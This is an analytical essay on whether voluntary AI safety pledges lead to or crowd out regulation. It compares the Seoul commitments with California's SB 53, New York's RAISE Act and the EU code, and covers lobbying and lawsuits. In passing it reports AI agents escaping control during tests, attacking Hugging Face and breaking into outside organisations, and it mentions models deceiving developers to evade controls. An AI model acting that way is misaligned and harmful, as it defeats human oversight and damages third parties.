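The labelling score is inflated because half of the companies got full marks despite making no models that produce audio or images. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Without the labelling commitment, the overall average drops to about 47%. The study's summary lists a score of 17% for protecting model weights, but it counts Palantir as zero, while the full table gives the company full marks. Protecting weights has the lowest score whichever figure is used for Palantir.

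Only seven of the 16 companies had published enough to show that they did internal red-teaming. But a score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good defences against theft has a decent reason not to describe them.

The method can also score companies too highly. A company that is good at publicity will have more documents to count, so a score based on its own publications can reward safety-washing. Wang and colleagues did catch a few exaggerated claims. Salesforce cited its reward scheme for people who report security flaws, but didn't specify that it covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing facts about its models toward a separate promise to share information with other companies and governments.

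The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. If so, that group's higher scores partly reflect what its companies were already doing rather than what the pledge changed.

The closest thing to a later audit is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are for safety in general, but the index also shows a broken promise. In Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, promised along with other companies to publish a safety framework, and two years later it had not done so.

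The reviewers also concluded that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public in ways that conflicted with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This conclusion comes close to accusing them of safety-washing, but it is easier to dispute than a finding that a document is missing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

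### Comparing what companies say with what they do

Safety-washing is easiest to detect when somebody can compare what a company says publicly with what it says privately. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could do this in 2026, when he investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. He sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public.

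If that is right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents. This would be selective disclosure if the unpublished incidents were just as serious, but more excusable if they were trivial or OpenAI was still investigating them.

Another warning sign is a company interpreting its promise more narrowly just as keeping it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety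 law*). It believed the model couldn't, though it had no definitive test for this ability.

OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. The wording may have been written in good faith, but the explanation would have been much more convincing if OpenAI had published it before it had a model to release.

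Outsiders seldom get to make such comparisons, because developers define what safety means, evaluate themselves and interpret the results, as Rost observes.

### Signing pledges and fighting bills

Researchers can also compare a company's pledges with its lobbying record. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, then opposed California's SB 1047 that summer. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, much as the three companies had just promised to do. But it would also have required outside audits and let the state sue over serious harm, so a company could have opposed it and still meant its promise.

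SB 53, which California passed in 2025, is a better test because it requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. OpenAI had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, yet it lobbied against the bill. In a public letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that August, it warned about the cost of state rules for small companies. It also asked him to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was openly trying to have voluntary agreements replace a state's own rules. Newsom still signed SB 53 in September, after Anthropic endorsed it earlier that month.

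Political spending shows a similar split. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation and oppose those who didn't. Meta set up its own campaign groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Brockman spent his own money, not OpenAI's, but he later signed the 2026 accord on the company's behalf.

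OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, and they had the two highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study, but they took opposite sides on SB 53. So neither a company's signature nor its record of documented compliance reliably predicts whether it will support a bill.

OpenAI then changed its position in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be needed. SB 53's framework rules apply only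 to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so they would affect small competitors only if California extended them.

OpenAI's larger rivals are a more likely target. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays", so it had reason to want its rivals to bear the same burden. It may also have hoped to influence a law that was coming anyway, or have been genuinely alarmed by the attack. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make developers embed outside evaluators. Two weeks later OpenAI signed the accord, which includes a voluntary version of outside checks.

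It would be more revealing to know what OpenAI wants to happen when an evaluator finds a problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour unless other rules support them, such as a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. A company that lobbied for that duty would put its own releases at risk, while one that supported the evaluators but opposed the duty might mainly want the reassurance they provide.

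Supporting a law doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its own promises. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the same month it gave money to Public First Action.

### Catching a company that breaks its word

Defenders reply that even a cynical promise gives critics something to use against the company. Without OpenAI's framework, the Midas Project would have had no text to quote. By the time it quoted the framework, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, had made that text legally binding. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) similarly argues that sustainability pledges can give employees leverage over their company, even if the company made them for marketing.

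The Seoul commitments have been useful in this way at least once. In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking them. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. The company said it was keeping its commitments. The letter embarrassed Google, but Britain still has no frontier AI bill.

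### Suing over a promise

The FTC's power over deceptive claims extends to promises to follow voluntary principles, according to *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye on the July 2023 pledge. The agency had already used this power against companies that falsely claimed to comply with transatlantic privacy schemes. Vague wording is only a partial defence, because the agency considers the overall impression a claim leaves on an ordinary consumer. The states have almost identical powers.

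The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over the White House pledges. Its AI cases have tended to concern ordinary product claims. Workado, for example, settled a case over its claim that its detector of AI-written text was "98 percent accurate" (Inside Privacy). In 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on deception by AI companies, but Holland & Knight (2026) reports that it concerns companies that distort a model's answers for undisclosed purposes.

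States have been more active. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over its marketing of ChatGPT as safe, including assurances to parents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which is closer to the subject of the pledges, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped while assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

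The same month, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same state law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The first four had signed the accord in September, as had SpaceX's xAI. A plaintiff in Hawaii has gone further, asking a court to pause OpenAI's products there until the company restores an earlier commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research, as he explains in *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* (Scientific American).

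The fines may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the fines would total $400,000, while the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) values OpenAI at more than $850 billion. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer as a separate violation. California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which would probably matter more than the fines.

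Deception law is also an awkward remedy for crowding out, because it protects consumers, not legislators. Under the test summarised in *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. A parent may well choose a chatbot because its maker says it is safe for teenagers, but few people choose one because its maker promised the White House to test whether it can help with biological weapons. That promise might well influence a senator.

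Companies can also protect themselves by promising and disclosing less. Lyon and Maxwell, who had earlier modelled how companies head off laws, found in *Greenwash* (2011) that punishing companies for selective disclosure can lead them to disclose less overall.

### Whether exposure leads to laws

If exposing a broken promise makes people want a law, safety-washing could eventually lead to the regulation it was meant to prevent. The growth in demands for regulation after the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach in Australia in 2026 seems consistent with this, but the attacks themselves gave people reason to be alarmed, whatever OpenAI had promised. The British letter about Gemini is a better example because it involved no disaster, and it produced no law.

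Exposure also depends on somebody noticing the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face told it. A promise to report such incidents would not have revealed this one sooner, because OpenAI didn't know about it.

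## Pledges as the first draft of a law

OpenAI promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and California's SB 53 has required it to publish one since January 2026. Defenders of voluntary pledges see this as how regulation normally develops. But a law can repeat a pledge without having been influenced by it, and it can repeat only the easy parts.

### How a promise could help a law pass

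Legislators who want to regulate frontier AI have to describe, in legal language, precautions that few companies have taken. If companies have kept a pledge for a year or two, drafters can borrow wording that works, and opponents can't easily argue that nobody could follow it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained in December 2025 that her state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators responded by copying much of SB 53, which resembles what companies had already promised.

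A pledge can also make a law cheaper. Suppose a safety framework would cost each of five companies 24. It would prevent harm worth 15 at each of the four fairly careful companies and harm worth 40 at the careless fifth. A law covering all five would cost 120 and prevent harm worth 100, so legislators might reasonably reject it. Then the careful companies adopt frameworks voluntarily and publish them, which lets the careless one copy their methods for only 12. A law would now add 12 in costs and prevent harm worth 40. Voluntary action makes the law more worthwhile here because the company that most needed a framework didn't adopt one, whereas in Maxwell and colleagues' model it makes a law less worthwhile by leaving less for the law to do.

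The careful companies then have a reason to lobby for the law. If the careless company uses its savings to take business worth 3 from each of them, and the law would prevent this but cost each of them 1 in paperwork, each would gain 2 from the law. Anthropic gave roughly this reason when it endorsed SB 53, saying that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. But a company whose rivals all keep the pledge gains little by making it compulsory.

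Courts can also turn a promise into a legal standard, since judges in negligence cases look at what similar companies do. Wildeford cites work by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung on when a developer might be liable, for example if it carelessly released an AI that created a computer worm or failed to take reasonable precautions against misuse. A victim's lawyer could ask why the company skipped a precaution its competitors had promised to take.

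A company can't always defend itself by pointing to common practice, though. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A court could therefore hold AI companies to a higher standard than the one they jointly pledged to meet.

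### From Seoul to the statutes

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces what the first sixteen companies promised on 21 May 2024. Each would publish a framework by the next AI summit, in Paris, setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The company would explain how it chose the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies also repeated all eight White House commitments of 2023 in a single sentence, so the 2023 pledge had served as a draft for the Seoul one.

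Legislators were already working on the same subject when the companies made the Seoul pledge. EU member states gave the AI Act their final approval that same day. In California, Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 that February, and it included a duty to write a safety protocol. If anything inspired that duty, it was probably the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had each published in 2023. The Seoul pledge could only have influenced texts written later.

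| | Seoul pledge | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as amended, New York | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Copied | Copied | Copied, but it goes to the regulator, with a public summary where necessary |
| Risk thresholds | Set them and explain the choice | Describe how the company defines them | Same as California | Set criteria for acceptable risk |
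| Stopping when risks stay too high | Don't develop or deploy | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| Outside assessment | Explain how outsiders take part, if at all | Copied | Copied | Strengthened to a general requirement, with exceptions |
| Reporting incidents to authorities | None | Added: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Added: 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Added: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
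| Whistleblower protection | None | Added | In the original Act, then dropped | Added |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates | Frameworks due by February 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

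The California column follows the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, and the New York column follows New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

SB 53 makes the main Seoul promise legally binding on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The companies had also promised in Seoul to explain any changes in their approach, and SB 53 gives them 30 days to do so. Legislators added a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They also required developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally.

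The biggest loss in going from the pledges to SB 53 was the promise to stop if a model can't be made safe enough. SB 53 lets a developer release such a model unless the developer's own framework forbids it. The law also requires little of the framework itself. For example, a developer has to describe how it "approaches" outside assessment, and one that avoids outside assessment could presumably comply by saying so.

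The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Most incidents count only if somebody has died or been injured, or if they have caused a disaster the law calls catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI could have argued that SB 53 didn't require it to report the best-known AI safety incident of the year. New York copied this definition.

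SB 53 contains one unusual way of turning guidance into law. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI had asked California to accept federal agreements or the EU code in place of state requirements. Legislators allowed a much narrower substitution, letting a company report incidents under a federal law, regulation or guidance document if the state has found that document's standards at least equivalent. A company that chooses this route but doesn't follow the federal document breaks California law, even if the document is only guidance.

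### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU passed its AI Act before the code of practice that supplies most of the detail of the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the code, published on 10 July 2025, with contributions from companies and campaign groups. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the final version. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chaired one of the drafting groups, had welcomed the Seoul pledge in 2024 but said regulation would have to accompany it, Tech Monitor reported.

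A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must prove their compliance another way. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would bring. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

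Of the sixteen companies that first signed in Seoul, eight signed the whole EU code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The other seven, including Meta, Samsung and Zhipu, are not on the Commission's list of signatories. France and Germany had opposed binding duties in 2023 partly to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but both companies are on the list.

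Meta's refusal was the most prominent. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025). Some of his objections may have concerned copyright, but Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. In Seoul, Meta had already promised much of what that chapter contains, including not to deploy a model whose risks stayed too high. It may have been more comfortable making that promise when no regulator would judge whether it had kept it.

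The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative, but by then the office expected developers to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way. OpenAI and Anthropic were among those questioned, after their agents had broken into outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents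 voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient.

In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both could begin that month or in January (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Both faced this scrutiny despite having signed the code. Under a pledge, an official who receives inadequate documents can only ask again, whereas the AI Office can fine a company for withholding information.

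However, the AI Act may not cover the summer's incidents, in which agents escaped during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers testing. The Seoul pledge has no such exemption, because the companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", during training. If the lawyers are right, the unenforceable pledge covered the incidents better than the binding law does.

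Enforcement also relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

### Evidence that the pledges mattered

In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, so the state needed mandatory reporting. This reasoning is very close to the defenders' theory. But legislators write such findings to justify a law, and these also cite hearing testimony and recommendations from a group of experts.

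New York's finding is almost identical, but New York copied so much of California's law that the two statutes are closer to one case of codification than two.

Other documents give the pledges less credit. The California governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), attributes the law to the expert report that Newsom had requested. It doesn't mention the Seoul commitments, though it does say that frameworks should incorporate industry best practices. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists three sources for the bill, all of them advocacy groups rather than AI developers: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project.

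When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, Wiener used the pledges to defend the bill, replying that it asked large developers to do what they had already committed to doing. This shows at least that a sponsor found the pledges useful when pressing for a law, but the argument didn't win over the companies. OpenAI had published a framework in 2023 and still lobbied against both SB 1047 and the milder SB 53, so a company that has already adopted a practice isn't always willing to accept a law requiring it.

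The legislature also seems not to have needed the pledges to pass a law. It passed SB 1047 in August 2024, about six months before the Seoul frameworks were due, so a majority was ready to regulate before most companies had shown that the practice worked. If the pledges made a law more likely, they probably did so by making it easier for Newsom to sign one.

### What SB 53 left out

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

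| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | The same, under the name "frontier AI framework" |
| General duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Dangerous models | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut a model down fully | None |
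| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Describe the use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Information on new models | Statement of compliance to the attorney general | Public report on each new model |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation | Ban on retaliation against staff who work on serious risks |
| Cloud providers | Check the identity of customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | None |
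| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's duties to write and disclose things but dropped most of its other duties. It also reduced the fines. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have been fined $100 million for its first harmful violation under SB 1047, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53. But SB 53 requires a public report on each new model, which SB 1047 didn't.

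This is the clearest American example of legislators replacing a strict bill with a moderate one after companies had made promises on the same subject, which raises the question of whether the pledges caused the change. SB 1047 had been fairly likely to become law, since both houses had passed it, although Newsom had expressed doubts. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do.

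Google, Meta, OpenAI and prominent investors opposed SB 1047, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he didn't argue that the companies' promises had made it unnecessary. Lobbying and his own doubts are enough to explain the veto.

The pledges may have had more influence on what came next. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and requiring practices that the large developers already followed was a safe choice. The pledges may therefore have helped him rescue part of the law, but they may also have made it easier for opponents to resist anything stricter. Nothing Newsom or Wiener said in public shows how large either effect was.

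### Companies that write their own rules

The most serious objection to the California and New York laws is that they make self-regulation compulsory without making it stricter. Each large developer still decides which thresholds to set and what to do when a model reaches them. The state can punish a developer for breaking its own framework but not for having a poor one.

Suppose a law requires developers to keep their pledges. One developer has promised to stop training if a model passes any of ten tests for dangerous abilities, while another has promised only to "consider appropriate measures". If both have models that pass a test, the first must stop training, but the second can continue once it has considered what measures to take. The law is strictest for the company that promised the most, which gives every company a reason to promise less.

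The fines are probably too small to create much of this incentive by themselves. If a company makes 20 precise promises and has a 5% chance of breaking each one every year, it can expect to break one a year and pay at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the framework rules cover, and much less for the largest. But a company may worry more about the publicity, or about other plaintiffs using the violation against it.

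OpenAI's conduct gives the objection some support. It began using its separate document for legal requirements three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53 by not following its Preparedness Framework. Complying with two different laws is reason enough for a new document, but the change also lets OpenAI argue that the more ambitious promises in the Preparedness Framework fall outside the framework the state can enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would still cover those promises.

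Weak content can spread from one state's law to another's, as it did in New York. The original RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit, banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Cooley, the amendments of March 2026 removed the audit and the ban and cut the fines by 90%. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes, and New York gave up stricter rules to follow it. The companies' practice therefore influenced California's standard, which then became New York's. This is a form of lock-in, even though the companies kept revising their own frameworks.

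SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Few were likely to try, but the ban means they can't make up for any weakness in the state law with stronger rules of their own.

### Adding to a thin law

Supporters of these laws can reply that legislators will find it easier to add duties to an existing law than to pass a new one. The best evidence comes from New York, where Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state senate, introduced two bills in May 2026 to restore some of the act's substance.

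The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026) would require the state to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. This would address the main objection, because a company could no longer comply by following a framework that promised almost nothing. The bill is only about a page long because the office that would write the standards already exists in law.

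The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would bring back yearly outside checks. The checker would report whether a company had followed its framework and where the framework needed more detail, so vague promises would at least attract public criticism. From 2029, companies could hire only checkers accredited by the state.

The new office, within New York's Department of Financial Services, can do some of this without another vote. Cooley notes that the office has broad power to make rules and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Developers will pay its running costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* allows it to fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file a required disclosure statement. Because the office has its own staff and income, it may notice gaps in the law that legislators would miss, and from 2028 it must recommend any changes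 it thinks necessary.

California's built-in review is narrower. The state's technology department must make recommendations every year, but only about the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. It doesn't have to consider whether the duties are strict enough. Still, even with the law in place, legislators added another law on audit standards in September 2026, and OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53.

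Early enforcement is weaker evidence about SB 53 than it may appear. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of his investigation of the company (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In his November lawsuit, he also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). But he is seeking fines under California's general unfair competition law, which is much older than SB 53, so he could have brought a case under it even if SB 53 had never passed. No court appears to have fined a company under SB 53 so far.

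Amendment is only partly reassuring, because legislators can use it to weaken a law as well as strengthen it. Amendments removed the RAISE Act's audits and its ban on dangerous deployments nine months before it was due to take effect. Congress could also override both states' laws.

A thin law can crowd out a strict one, much as a pledge can. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and a thin one 3. If legislators who refuse the thin law have a 50% chance of getting the strict one later, holding out is worth 5 on average. If accepting the thin law cuts that chance to 20%, accepting is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, so they should hold out. But if refusing gave them only a 20% chance of a strict law, they should accept the thin one, because it is worth at least 3 and holding out is worth 2.

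New York was probably closer to the second situation. Its legislators had already passed a strict bill, but Hochul signed it only after they agreed to amend it. Unless they could override her veto or wait for another governor, refusing a thin law would realistically have left them without one.
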